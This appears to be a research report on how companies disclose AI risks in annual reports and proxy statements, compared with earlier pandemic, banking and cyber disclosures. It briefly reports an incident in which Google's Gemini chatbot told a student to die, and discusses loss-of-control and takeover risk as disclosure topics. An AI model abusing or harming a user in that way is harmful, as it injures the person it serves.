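Published figures for the share of US companies with AI disclosures in their annual reports range from 43% to 89% for roughly the same year. The highest comes from *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by consultants at the Brattle Group. They counted 55 S&P 500 companies that used an AI term in their 10-K for 2019 and 444 for 2024. They included any company that used a term anywhere in the filing, even if it only advertised its machine learning. They also found that the discussion of AI appeared mainly in the description of the business until 2022, but that most of it was in the risk factors by 2024.

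Company size explains much of the gap between the Maastricht team's 43% and the Conference Board's figures, because most of the 7,000 companies are far smaller than those in the S&P 500. In the UK results for 2025, 68.6% of reports from companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, named an AI risk, compared with 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, the London market for smaller companies.

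The Conference Board's 72% and 83% both refer to 2025, but the lower figure covers filings available by 15 August and the higher one uses data from December. Companies whose financial year ends in the summer file in the autumn, which probably explains part of the gap. Vien noted that the organisation also defines AI broadly, including robotics and automation. Its figure for 2024 has some independent support. Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school separately reviewed the S&P 500's risk factors and found that over 60% of the companies disclosed AI risks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*.

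For *Their capital at risk*, a report from the Autonomy Institute, a British research group, Greaves (2025) compared the two latest 10-Ks for each of the 503 shares in the S&P 500 (three companies have two classes of share in the index). Greaves used software to match sentences in the old and new filings, and a language model to classify whether each change added or expanded an AI risk. Replacing "AI" with "artificial intelligence" did not count. By this measure, 380 companies, or 76%, had added to their warnings within a year.

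The 76% of companies that expanded their warnings about AI must all name an AI risk, so the share that name one should be at least 76%. But the Conference Board put that share at 72% for almost the same period. The two organisations must have used different filings or different thresholds for what counts as an AI risk, so differences of a few points between any of these counts mean little. The jump from 12% to 58% is far too large to explain in this way, and it also appears in the UK data.

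### The risks that companies name

Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories give the fullest breakdown. A report can fall into several of them.

| Type of AI risk | Share of UK reports, 2022 | Share of UK reports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and strategy | 3.1% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6% | 25.7% |
| Operational and technical failure | 3.1% | 24.2% |
| Regulation and compliance | 2.4% | 20.5% |
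| Reputation and ethics | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Suppliers | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Workforce | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Environment | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Legal risks were the most common in the Maastricht team's sample of 50 US companies, followed by competitive risks. A Blackstone infrastructure fund, for example, warned that the EU's AI Act could bring "additional compliance burdens". Other companies feared that they would adopt AI too slowly or lose customers to rivals that used it better. In the Conference Board's count, reputational risk was the most common, cited by 38% of S&P 500 companies. Companies worried that a chatbot would insult a customer or that an expensive AI project would fail in public.

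The order varies so much partly because the categories overlap. A bank might warn that criminals could clone an executive's voice, trick an employee into sending money and embarrass the bank. One reader might call this only a cybersecurity risk, while another might add misinformation and reputation. Jaworski and Sutton measured agreement between a person and a model by dividing the number of categories both chose for a passage by the number that either chose. If the person chose only cybersecurity and the model chose all three, the score would be one third. The average over the test passages was 0.33. The model often added reasonable categories that the person had left out.

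The S&P 500 figures have the same problem. The Conference Board found that 20% of companies cited AI-related cybersecurity risks in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Greaves found that 193 companies, or 39%, had added or expanded warnings about malicious users of AI in a single year. The share of companies that name any AI risk is therefore much more reliable than the share that name a particular type.

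Few companies write about job losses. Greaves found that the new wording rarely mentioned them, and the Maastricht team found nothing about AI displacing workers across society in their 444 sentences. The UK workforce category reached 8.5%, but it also covers skill shortages, retraining and low morale.

Jaworski and Sutton's model would probably put a company that expects AI to shrink its own market under competition instead. If the bookkeeping software company included its analyst's warning in its annual report, for example, the model would most likely group the company with those that fear being slow to buy the latest software. The categories therefore cannot show how many companies have named a transformative risk.

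### Catastrophe and loss of control

The Maastricht team sorted the societal risks using a taxonomy of 24 subcategories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One subcategory covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human values, another covers AI with dangerous capabilities, and a third covers the loss of human agency. A warning about an AI takeover would clearly have fit among these, but the published results show no company in any of the three. The sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop advanced AI. Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", but the risks it then described were to its products, efficiency and profits.

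One subcategory, which includes about half of the 50 companies, is harder to interpret because it combines cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm. The researchers say these disclosures are about cyberattacks, and their example, from the energy technology company Baker Hughes, is about hackers with better tools. A warning about an engineered epidemic would have been counted in the same subcategory, so the totals would not reveal it.

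Fifty companies are also too few to rule out a rare disclosure. Roughly 3,000 US companies mentioned AI in their risk factors for 2024. If 2% of them, about 60 companies, had warned of a loss of control over AI, a random sample of 50 would still miss them all 36% of the time. Such warnings are unlikely to be common, though, because if 10% of companies had written one, the chance of missing them all would be only about 0.5%. The evidence is a little weaker than these figures suggest, because they assume a random sample and the team chose the ten technology companies for their size.

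None of Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories is specifically for catastrophe. Their model would probably have classified a warning about uncontrollable AI as technical failure or national security, or left it uncategorized if the wording was vague. To check for missing categories, they gave the model 100 passages about AI risk and had it generate its own labels. It processed 96 passages and produced 107 labels, many nearly identical, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. None of the themes suggested a missing category.

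This suggests that catastrophe is not a frequent subject in the reports of large UK companies. But the test also missed four of the researchers' ten existing categories, including technical failure, which appears in about a quarter of all 2025 reports, so it cannot show that a rarer theme is absent. Even with perfect labelling, a random sample of 96 passages would have a 38% chance of missing a theme found in 1% of passages. The test's passages came from only 15 companies, which makes an omission even more likely, and merging the labels could have hidden an unusual one inside a broader theme.

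Searching annual reports directly for "artificial general intelligence" would be more informative. The Maastricht team's search terms included the phrase and its abbreviation, AGI, but the team did not report how many companies used either. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a bank or a retailer has ever mentioned it. The team released its search tool, so anyone could run the search and read the results.

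If companies outside AI development do leave catastrophic AI risks out of their annual reports, this may be partly because the SEC discourages generic warnings. Its rules still allow a company to mention existential risk, as Anthropic did in its Form S-1.

### How specific the warnings are

Jaworski and Sutton graded each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as AI regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would occur or what the company is doing to prevent it. A substantive passage must describe both a specific mechanism and a concrete response. The researchers' example is a company that spends £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a set date.

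In 2025, 643 reports named an AI risk. The researchers classed 11.0% of them as boilerplate, 78.5% as moderate and 10.4% as substantive. The last group, 67 reports, made up 4.3% of all those published that year.

The researchers gave each report the grade that most of its passages received. A report with one detailed passage and three vague ones would count as moderate, so more than 4.3% of reports may contain some substantive wording. But the moderate grade is generous. The researchers' own example, "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", could appear unchanged in thousands of companies' reports. By the usual meaning of boilerplate, the true share of boilerplate must be well above 11%.

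The Maastricht team also found broad, generic language in all three groups, though they did not measure how common it was. The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's data or to misuse by third parties, and seldom to their own development of the technology. One exception was Cognizant, an IT services company, which explained that it had to test AI applications for security, accuracy and bias, and that the cost could reduce its profit margins.

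Only detailed passages are likely to do more than name a risk. In one invented example from Jaworski and Sutton's instructions to the model, a company audits every AI system for bias, with quarterly reviews by the risk committee and reports to the board. A real passage like that would give investors some evidence of who was responsible for the risk and how the directors were told about it. It would still not show what the directors decided or include an estimate of the risk's likelihood. The researchers did not require such an estimate for any grade.

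The requirement to describe a response also makes it hard for a warning of catastrophe to be rated substantive. If a hospital chain explained in detail how an AI-driven attack might disable every hospital in the country at once, the passage would be rated moderate at best unless it also described a concrete measure, such as paper records for two weeks of treatment.

Vagueness has several possible causes, and Jaworski and Sutton could not tell which mattered most. Annual reports may be a poor place for detail on a new subject. Many companies have only begun to manage AI risks and may have little to describe. Others may want to show regulators they are aware of AI without committing to anything, or may fear that a precise statement will help someone sue them.

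Reports of actual harm are rarer still. The model found nine passages, in seven of the 9,821 reports, that it classed as describing past incidents caused by AI. The researchers read all nine and confirmed five, in four reports. They concluded that companies disclose incidents elsewhere, if at all, and that the count is a poor measure of how often AI causes harm.

### Whether companies learned or copied

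The increase could reflect thousands of companies recognising a new danger within about two years, or their lawyers adding a paragraph after reading other companies' filings.

Lawyers have openly described the pressure to copy. A partner at the law firm Goodwin told a trade publication that companies "risk being the outlier if not mentioning AI in filings", as quoted in Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025). Companies can easily find wording to adapt, such as the sample sentence in Cooley's *The Most Common AI "Risk Factor" Categories*, which sets out the usual types of AI risk. Adding a warning takes almost no effort and can protect the company. Greaves explained that if the risk later happens, the company can point to the warning as proof that it did not mislead its shareholders. Deloitte and the University of Southern California found that risk factor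 sections as a whole have kept growing, even though the SEC changed its rules in 2020 to shorten them.

The UK figures for small companies also suggest that rules and advisers strongly influence what companies report. In 2025, 30.4% of AIM reports described the company's use of AI, but only 6.4% named a risk from it. On London's main market the figures were 55.6% and 57.8%. Small companies that use AI presumably face some of the same errors, lawsuits and dependence on suppliers as larger ones. The law also requires AIM companies to describe their principal risks, but they do not have to follow the UK's corporate governance code, and they have less money for lawyers. The AIM figures are less certain than the others because the researchers did not test their model on any AIM reports.

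Other evidence suggests that companies are learning about the risks. Intel wrote in one year that attackers "may leverage" AI to develop hacking tools and in the next that they "are leveraging" it. Greaves found similar changes at Salesforce, Visa and Gen Digital. eBay disclosed that someone had used AI to imitate a senior leader's voice in an unsuccessful attack. These companies were probably describing something that had happened to them or to others they knew of. But lawyers also have a reason to insist on such changes. In 2023 a US appeals court upheld fraud complaints against Meta for describing the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility when it had already occurred.

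The number of detailed UK reports has also grown, from about 17 published in 2022 to 67 in 2025, which suggests that companies were not only copying one another. But the number of vague reports grew faster, and since 2023 only about one in ten of the reports that name an AI risk has been detailed. Most companies that began naming AI as a risk therefore did so without explaining how it affected them or what they were doing about it.

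A quarter of US companies mention AI only as a risk, which could reflect either real exposure or copied language. For example, a bank that makes little use of AI might warn about it because criminals could use AI to steal from the bank, or because it copied a paragraph from a larger bank's report.

The timing does not show whether companies copied each other's reports. ChatGPT reached every company at once, so many would have changed their reports together even if none had read anyone else's. The large jump came a year later, which left time for copying but also for companies to try the technology and discuss it internally.

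New laws don't fully explain the rise either. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar rise after 2023 among 350 large European companies. It attributed the European rise to stricter regulation, and the American one mostly to business use and expected pressure from investors. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, months after companies published the reports with the largest jump, although they could already anticipate it.

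A better test would compare the wording of companies that share a law firm with that of companies that share only an industry. If clients of the same firm used nearly identical sentences across industries, copying would be the more likely explanation. Neither large study made that comparison. It may become harder to make because companies can now draft these passages with AI, which could produce similar wording even when no lawyer has copied anything.

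The most plausible explanation combines the two, with companies learning from experience that AI made fraud easier and created legal problems, while lawyers spread standard wording to companies that had little to add. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) similarly calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" but treats companies' choice of which risks to highlight as informative.

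Neither process is likely to produce a warning of catastrophe. Companies that learn from incidents will not describe an AI takeover before one happens, and lawyers who follow other companies' filings will not warn of one until another company has. Anthropic's S-1 now gives them wording to borrow, though it comes from a company that builds the technology. Most US companies will file their next 10-Ks in early 2027. If banks and retailers then start mentioning existential risk in words close to Anthropic's, that will be weak evidence that their boards have discussed it.

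## Whether company filings warned of earlier catastrophes

In 2018, two years before Covid-19 shut down much of the world economy, 509 of 2,427 US companies' annual reports on Form 10-K (21%) used at least one of 18 disease terms in their risk factors. The terms ranged from "pandemic", "epidemic" and "SARS" to the vaguer "health concerns", and even a passing mention counted. The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of the filings. These figures leave out drug makers and other healthcare companies, which write about disease as part of their business.

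### Pandemics before Covid-19

The danger of a pandemic was well known. Flu pandemics had spread in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, roughly one every 25 years, or about 4% a year. The World Health Organization and Bill Gates had both warned publicly that the world was not ready for another. Companies that listed other unlikely disasters still left out pandemics. Southwest Airlines, for example, named tornadoes, earthquakes, acts of war and computer viruses, but used none of the 18 terms.

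The use of disease terms varied widely by industry. Among restaurant and hotel companies, 75% used one, compared with 68% of food companies, about 30% of retailers and less than 6% of oil companies. No company in coal, gold, textiles or shipbuilding used one. The four companies with the most mentions all did most of their business in Asia, where the 2003 SARS outbreak had hit hardest. Companies seem to have been influenced more by experience than by public warnings.

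The industries that wrote most about disease did not lose the most in the crash of February and March 2020, when the average US company lost 38% of its value. The correlation between the percentage of companies in an industry that named the risk and the industry's stock returns was 0.137. It would have been strongly negative if companies had judged their own exposure well. With about 45 industries, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than a third of the time, so there was probably no real relationship.

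Differences between industries could explain the slightly positive figure more simply than better preparation by companies that named pandemics. Food and soft-drink makers often named the risk and lost relatively little, probably because people still had to eat. Oil companies rarely named it and lost nearly 60%, partly because Saudi Arabia and Russia started a price war. Comparing industries also cannot show whether a hotel chain that named pandemics had more cash or a better plan than one that did not.

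The wording gives little sign of preparation either. CNO Financial Group, an insurer, used the word "pandemic" more than any other company. Its two paragraphs under a heading about disasters and pandemics gave no details beyond the possibility that one could happen.

Companies also had a reason to leave pandemics out. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) recount in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* that after the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC pressed companies to leave out risks that could apply to any business. When Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, warned that market conditions could reduce the value of its pension assets, an SEC official wrote that it was not clear "why such risk would be unique to you and your business". Many companies had just suffered this kind of loss. The same objection could apply to warnings about a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, since neither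 risk is unique to one company.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

Banks should have found it easier to warn of the 2008 crisis, because much of the danger was in loans and securities they owned, but as a group they warned late. The average number of risks that national banks listed in their 10-Ks rose significantly between 2008 and 2009, when the crisis was already under way. The banks' wording also became more negative, and they used more of the terms newspapers were using about the crisis. Banks that warned earlier seem to have managed their operations better during the crisis. This is some evidence that banks that name a risk also tend to prepare for it, although good management might explain both.

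Hanley and Hoberg (2016), in *Dynamic Interpretation of Emerging Systemic Risks*, found more advance warning in banks' 10-Ks, but only by combining the text with share prices. They sorted what banks wrote about risk into 18 themes, such as mortgages and rating agencies. For each quarter, they tested whether the share prices of banks that wrote about the same themes moved together unusually closely. If so, investors were probably starting to worry about a danger those banks shared.

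The signal was far above its normal level by the second quarter of 2005 and even stronger by the end of 2006. The VIX, a standard measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing, did not rise significantly until 2008. Banks that were more exposed to the emerging themes in early 2006 were more likely to fail later.

These results are compatible with the evidence that banks warned late. Before the crisis, banks already wrote about mortgages and interest rates, which would contribute to it, but a reader of one bank's report could not easily have told that these risks had become urgent. Investors' trades supplied a rough estimate of how much they mattered. The method may also raise false alarms. In 2016 Hanley and Hoberg reported that risk had been building up again since 2014, but cautioned that it was too early to say whether a crisis would follow. No crisis on the scale of 2008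 occurred in the next several years.

### Cybersecurity before and after the SEC asked

In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cyberattacks. It expanded the guidance in 2018 and adopted binding rules in 2023, so researchers can compare what companies disclosed before and after each change.

*SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) found that before the SEC's 2011 guidance, companies that named cyber risk in their filings were more likely to report an incident later. After the guidance, this link was no longer statistically significant, although the length of the warning was still related to later incidents. The researchers suggest that the SEC may have unintentionally encouraged companies to name the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

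By 2018 more than 90% of companies in the Russell 3000 mentioned cyber risk in their filings, according to Audit Analytics, a research firm. Yet only 29 of the 84 breaches it counted at SEC-registered companies in 2017 appeared in SEC filings. Some of the other 55 may have been too small to matter to investors.

Companies also write more about cyber risk after a severe breach. In a comparison of 279 annual reports that followed a data breach with 279 from similar companies without one, both groups of companies expanded their cyber warnings. The breached companies expanded theirs more only if the breach was severe. The increase was larger when the press had paid more attention to the company's security.

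The SEC (2023) now requires companies to explain each year how they manage cyber risk, in addition to naming it, and to report material incidents promptly. The annual account must describe the board's oversight and management's role, so it covers the third step of registering a risk, which is giving it an owner. In its 10-K of February 2024, for example, AT&T warned in general terms under risk factors that cyberattacks could harm its operations. The new section on managing cyber risk named the audit committee and the chief information security officer as responsible. Two months later, hackers copied records of AT&T customers' calls and texts from an outside cloud platform.

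Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied 3,440 of these new sections from 2024. Most of the content was new rather than moved from elsewhere in the report. But companies that had suffered incidents did not write longer or more specific sections than others, and investors and analysts barely reacted. Vague wording does not always mean poor management, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help hackers. Industry experts told the researchers that the main benefit was internal, because companies had to document their procedures formally.

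The rules on incidents had mixed results. The law firm Paul Hastings found that companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the rules took effect, IT Brew (2025) reported. But a review by BreachRx, which sells incident-response software, found that 52% of the filings contained only vague boilerplate about what had happened, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024). Roughly two thirds of the incident filings made since the rules took effect use headings other than the one the SEC created for material incidents, mainly a catch-all for miscellaneous events, according to *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026).

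### How much investors learn from risk factors

Research on ordinary risks gives some reason to take the risk factors in company filings seriously. Earlier work reviewed by Hope and colleagues found that companies with more debt write more about debt, and companies that pay little tax write more about tax. Companies that use more risk-related words also tend to have more volatile share prices afterwards.

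Hope and colleagues used software to measure how specific a company's risk factors were. It counted the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence about "one supplier" in "one of our geographic segments". Share prices moved more in the three days around a filing when its risk factors were more specific.

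Companies that write specific risk factors may differ in other ways, so the researchers tested the text of 2006 filings against share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required a risk factors section in annual reports. They found no effect, which suggests that investors were reacting to the text itself. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley also benefited from specific risk factors. The gap between their best and worst cases for a company predicted how far its share price would stray from their main forecast, but only for companies with more specific risk factors.

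In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) reached a more sceptical conclusion. They confirmed that share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but found much weaker reactions from 2009 to 2014. The link between a company's risk factors and its later risk of bankruptcy also weakened. The decline came largely from new warnings, which investors might have been expected to find most useful, and was not explained by paragraphs that companies repeated every year. This finding is relevant to AI because most warnings about AI are also new.

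Both findings could be right if the average warning became less informative while specific warnings remained informative. A warning of AI catastrophe would score low on Hope and colleagues' measure because it would probably contain few names, dates or figures. Market reactions are also a poor test of such a warning, because investors can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction as they can from predicting a recession.

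### Naming a risk and preparing for it

Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, studied 61 US companies hit between 2018 and 2021 by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They sorted 7,681 statements from the companies' 10-Ks by subject, separating warnings from precautions. The table gives the share of companies that made each kind of statement, with the median number of statements in brackets.

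| Subject | Year before the attack | Year of the attack | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | 98% (11) | 98% (11) | 100% (16) |
| Precautions against an attack | 57% (1) | 67% (1) | 76% (2) |
| Damage from an attack | 35% (0) | 87% (5) | 92% (3) |
| Response to an attack | 3% (0) | 55% (1) | 34% (0) |

Nearly all the companies had named cyber risk before the attack, but more than 40% described no precautions. Some may have taken precautions without writing about them. Even after an attack, the typical company added only one statement about precautions in three years. The SEC's 2023 rules had a much larger effect. By the end of the study, 38 of the 61 companies had published a report with the new section. Counting those sections raises the share of companies that described precautions in their 2023 reports from 72% to 96%, and the median number of these statements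 from 1 to 19.

Descriptions of precautions may also be a better guide to later incidents. *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013) found that security warnings were less likely to be followed by incidents when they described precautions. Those precautions may have made the companies safer.

Mandatory disclosure can also change what companies do. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings, according to research cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). But safety records are harder to fill with boilerplate than descriptions of possible risks.

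### What the comparison suggests about AI

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn of AI harms before they happen. They matched 1,901 incidents to the SEC filings of the companies that provided or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked whether each company had named the incident's type of risk before the incident and in its next regular filing afterward.

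Companies named the risk both before and after 44.5% of the incidents. They named it only afterwards for 5.2%, and not at all for 50%. The first figure is based on a lenient count, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. For example, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, its parent company Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after it happened.

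Banks and ransomware victims wrote more about a danger in their filings after it had hurt them, but companies whose AI hurt other people mostly did not. These companies added the relevant risk to their next filing after only 99 (9%) of the 1,049 incidents they had not warned about. Harm to outsiders is material only if it is likely to hurt the company too. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, though it could also ruin the company.

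Pandemics were in one respect an easier case than AI catastrophe, because boards could have estimated a rough probability from past outbreaks. Even so, four out of five companies did not name the risk in their filings. There have been no AI takeovers from which to estimate a probability, and no smaller version for companies to learn from, as companies in Asia apparently learned from SARS.

The people who build AI have publicly warned about it, and Anthropic has included its own warnings in a document for investors. Warnings about pandemics came from health officials and philanthropists, whom a company's lawyers could more easily ignore. Companies also give AI far more attention now than they gave disease in 2018, since 43% of US companies named some AI risk in their reports for 2024. But a company that names AI errors or lawsuits has not warned of a catastrophe, just as Southwest did not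 warn of a pandemic by mentioning tornadoes.

Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has so far declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI. If the SEC only asked companies to name catastrophic AI risk, most would probably do so within a few years, and readers would learn little from the warnings about which companies were exposed or prepared. A rule modelled on the 2023 cyber requirements would at least require companies to say who was responsible and what they had done.

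## What proxy statements say about who oversees AI

No SEC rule requires US companies to say who oversees AI, but many of the largest now disclose this voluntarily in their proxy statements. These statements are the best public evidence on whether companies have given AI risk an owner, which is the third step of registering a risk. Published figures for the share of companies that disclose board oversight of AI range from 8% to 54% for roughly the same period.

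### Three counts of board oversight

EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* covers 80 of the Fortune 100, the US companies with the highest revenue. It includes only those that had filed a proxy statement and a 10-K by 31 July 2025. Of the 80, 48% mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16% a year earlier.

Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) are the two large proxy advisers, firms that research companies and recommend to investors how they should vote. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for Glass Lewis, found that 54% of the S&P 100, a selection of the largest companies in the S&P 500, disclosed oversight of AI by the board or a committee in 2025. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covered a far broader group and found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI.

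| Who counted | Companies | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | AI mentioned in the account of risk oversight | 48% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | A committee responsible for AI | 40% |
| Glass Lewis | S&P 100 | Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 54% |
| Glass Lewis | S&P 100 | An AI policy | 45% |
| ISS | 3,048 companies | Board oversight of AI | 8% |
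| ISS | 3,048 companies | An AI policy | 9% |

All three can be right, mainly because the largest companies are a small part of the market. The S&P 100 makes up about 3% of ISS's companies. If ISS counted the same 54 companies as Glass Lewis, only 191 of the other 2,948, or 6.5%, disclosed oversight. Smaller companies, with fewer committees and less money for lawyers, disclose much less.

The tests for board oversight also differ. A company could count toward EY's 48% by listing AI among the risks its board oversees. ISS did not explain what it accepted as oversight, and a stricter test would lower its figure. Even in the S&P 100, only 28% of companies disclosed both board oversight and an AI policy, and about 29% disclosed neither.

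Readers can also mistake which companies a percentage covers. Wenger found that 63% of the S&P 100 companies that disclosed any oversight had assigned AI to a committee, which is about 34% of the whole S&P 100. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian organisation that advises investors, told Alphabet's shareholders that the 63% applied to all S&P 100 companies (SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026)).

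### From naming AI to briefing the board

EY checked the same 80 companies for several kinds of disclosure. AI appeared in the risk factors of 89%. Fewer than half as many assigned AI oversight to a committee, and only seven companies (9%) gave any indication of how often managers reported on AI to the directors. The table compares AI with cybersecurity.

| What the companies disclosed | AI, 2025 | Cybersecurity, 2025 | Cybersecurity, 2019 |
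|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee oversees it | 40% | 96% | 81% |
| Which executive role briefs the board | 8% | 89% | 27% |
| How often managers report to the board or committee | 9% | 99% | 44% |
| A director has expertise in it, or the board wants one who does | 44% | 86% | 53% |

The SEC's 2023 rules on cyber risk explain part of the difference. But the share of companies disclosing how often managers report on cybersecurity had already risen to 77% by 2023, before the rules applied, so disclosure about AI could also improve without a rule. A rule doesn't guarantee precise disclosure either, since in 2025 only 60% of the companies gave a specific frequency for cybersecurity reports, such as yearly or quarterly, and the rest used words like "regularly".

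Across the wider market, the gap between naming AI as a risk and assigning responsibility for it looks larger. While 43% of US companies named an AI risk in their 10-Ks for 2024, only 8% of the companies in ISS's sample disclosed that their board oversees AI.

Companies are more open about linking AI to pay. EY found that 31% of the 80 companies considered AI when setting executives' pay. Some pay plans reward greater use of AI. *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America* (Chen, 2026) reports that Textron, an aerospace and defence company, is replacing the environmental and social measure in its annual bonus plan with one for AI adoption, weighted at 5%. An executive whose bonus depends on AI adoption has a reason not to escalate a warning about AI.

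### What counts as AI experience

Companies advertise their directors' knowledge of AI more readily than they explain how the board uses it. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with AI experience in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. The share of individual directors credited with it rose from 1% to 5%. That 5% is roughly 270 people, or an average of between one and two at each of the 185 or so companies that cited any.

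EY found that directors' "AI experience" ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Newly appointed directors with such experience included the chief executive of an AI company and a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI companies. Most companies that added AI to a biography in the year to 2025 did so for someone already on the board, so the increase in reported AI experience reflects rewritten biographies and extra training more than recruitment.

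In ISS's broader group, 481 companies, or 16%, had a director with what ISS considered specialized AI skills. About half as many disclosed board oversight of AI. Many boards therefore have a director who could lead AI oversight but have not told shareholders that anyone does. In the five sectors with the most such boards, only 128 companies had two or more directors with these skills, and ISS warned that relying on one person is risky.

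None of these counts distinguishes directors who understand the AI business from those who have studied how advanced systems might escape control. A venture investor may be very good at judging whether a company is overpaying for software, but have no better basis than the other directors for estimating whether the chance of an AI takeover is 1% or 10%.

### Audit committees and technology committees

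In EY's group, 21% of companies gave the audit committee some responsibility for AI, while 25% gave it to one or more other committees, and some did both. Audit committees already oversee cybersecurity at 75% of S&P 500 companies, according to Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026). Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) mentions a concern that new subjects are overloading these committees, and that this may be contributing to a rise in accounting problems.

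When a committee's agenda is full, rare risks are the most likely to be left out, because nothing forces the committee to discuss them in any particular quarter, whereas the accounts have legal deadlines. Suppose an audit committee meets nine times a year for three hours and spends two thirds of that time on the accounts and the auditor. That leaves nine hours for everything else. If AI is one of six subjects that share those hours equally, it gets 90 minutes a year, and AI-related fraud, copyright and data leaks will take up most of them.

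Technology committees have more room for such a discussion, and their members are more likely to follow the research. Henderson and Smith found that 17% of S&P 500 boards had one in 2026, up from 10% in 2018. EY found that companies that assigned AI oversight to a committee other than audit tended to describe the committee's work more fully and were more likely to include the duty in its charter.

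A technology committee is also a better place for the bookkeeping company's memo. The analyst is asking whether the product has a future, which is a question of strategy, and Risk Management Magazine warns that an audit committee's focus on risk may leave too little attention for strategy. But most large companies have no technology committee, and those that exist have a conflict of their own, because they may have to judge the dangers of AI projects they have supported.

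Creating a new committee does not necessarily increase the time directors have for oversight. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a risk and compliance committee that the board set up in October 2025, after settling a shareholder lawsuit over the board's oversight. The new committee met once that year. Its three members also make up the audit committee, which met 13 times. One of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the pay committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. Other directors may attend committee meetings, but these three are responsible for both committees' agendas.

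Neither kind of committee is well suited to overseeing all of a transformative risk. Manual backups and cash reserves fit the audit committee's work, while the future of the company's market is a question of strategy. A board that assigns the risk to one committee therefore still needs a fixed time to discuss it in full, or it may never consider the parts together.

### Briefings, escalation and extreme scenarios

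Alphabet is a useful test of how much a proxy statement reveals, because its subsidiary Google develops the Gemini models and could itself create a catastrophic risk. The part of its 2026 proxy statement on the board's role in overseeing risk does not mention AI by name. The full board is assigned strategy, product innovation and cybersecurity, and committees are assigned finance, operations, legal matters and pay. Elsewhere, the board's chair, John Hennessy, wrote that the directors were "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development.

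Alphabet's directors receive a company-wide risk assessment once a year, along with other reports from management. Committees report to the full board "when appropriate", and the board regularly reviews risks that the committees have escalated. Alphabet does not disclose a threshold for escalation in its proxy statement, such as a model failing a safety test or an incident causing a certain amount of harm. Investors therefore cannot tell which warnings would reach the board between annual assessments.

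Alphabet was more specific when it opposed a shareholder proposal on AI. According to SHARE, the board explained for the first time since its reorganisation that the full board and three committees share oversight of AI. It listed areas that AI may affect, including privacy, competition, regulation, child welfare, human rights and reputation. The list does not include mass harm or loss of control over AI systems, both of which Anthropic names in its own investor filing.

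Companies outside the technology industry face different dangers but use similarly open-ended language. At Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and aircraft, the full board primarily oversees AI and three committees handle parts of the work, according to the 2025 proxy passages that Wenger quotes. One committee "regularly assesses" AI in classified programmes, another discusses its use in accounting, and a third oversees a plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles. At Citigroup, a technology committee reviews AI among the trends that could affect the bank's strategy, and managers inform it about their policies on generative AI. None of these passages specifies what would trigger escalation or describes an extreme scenario.

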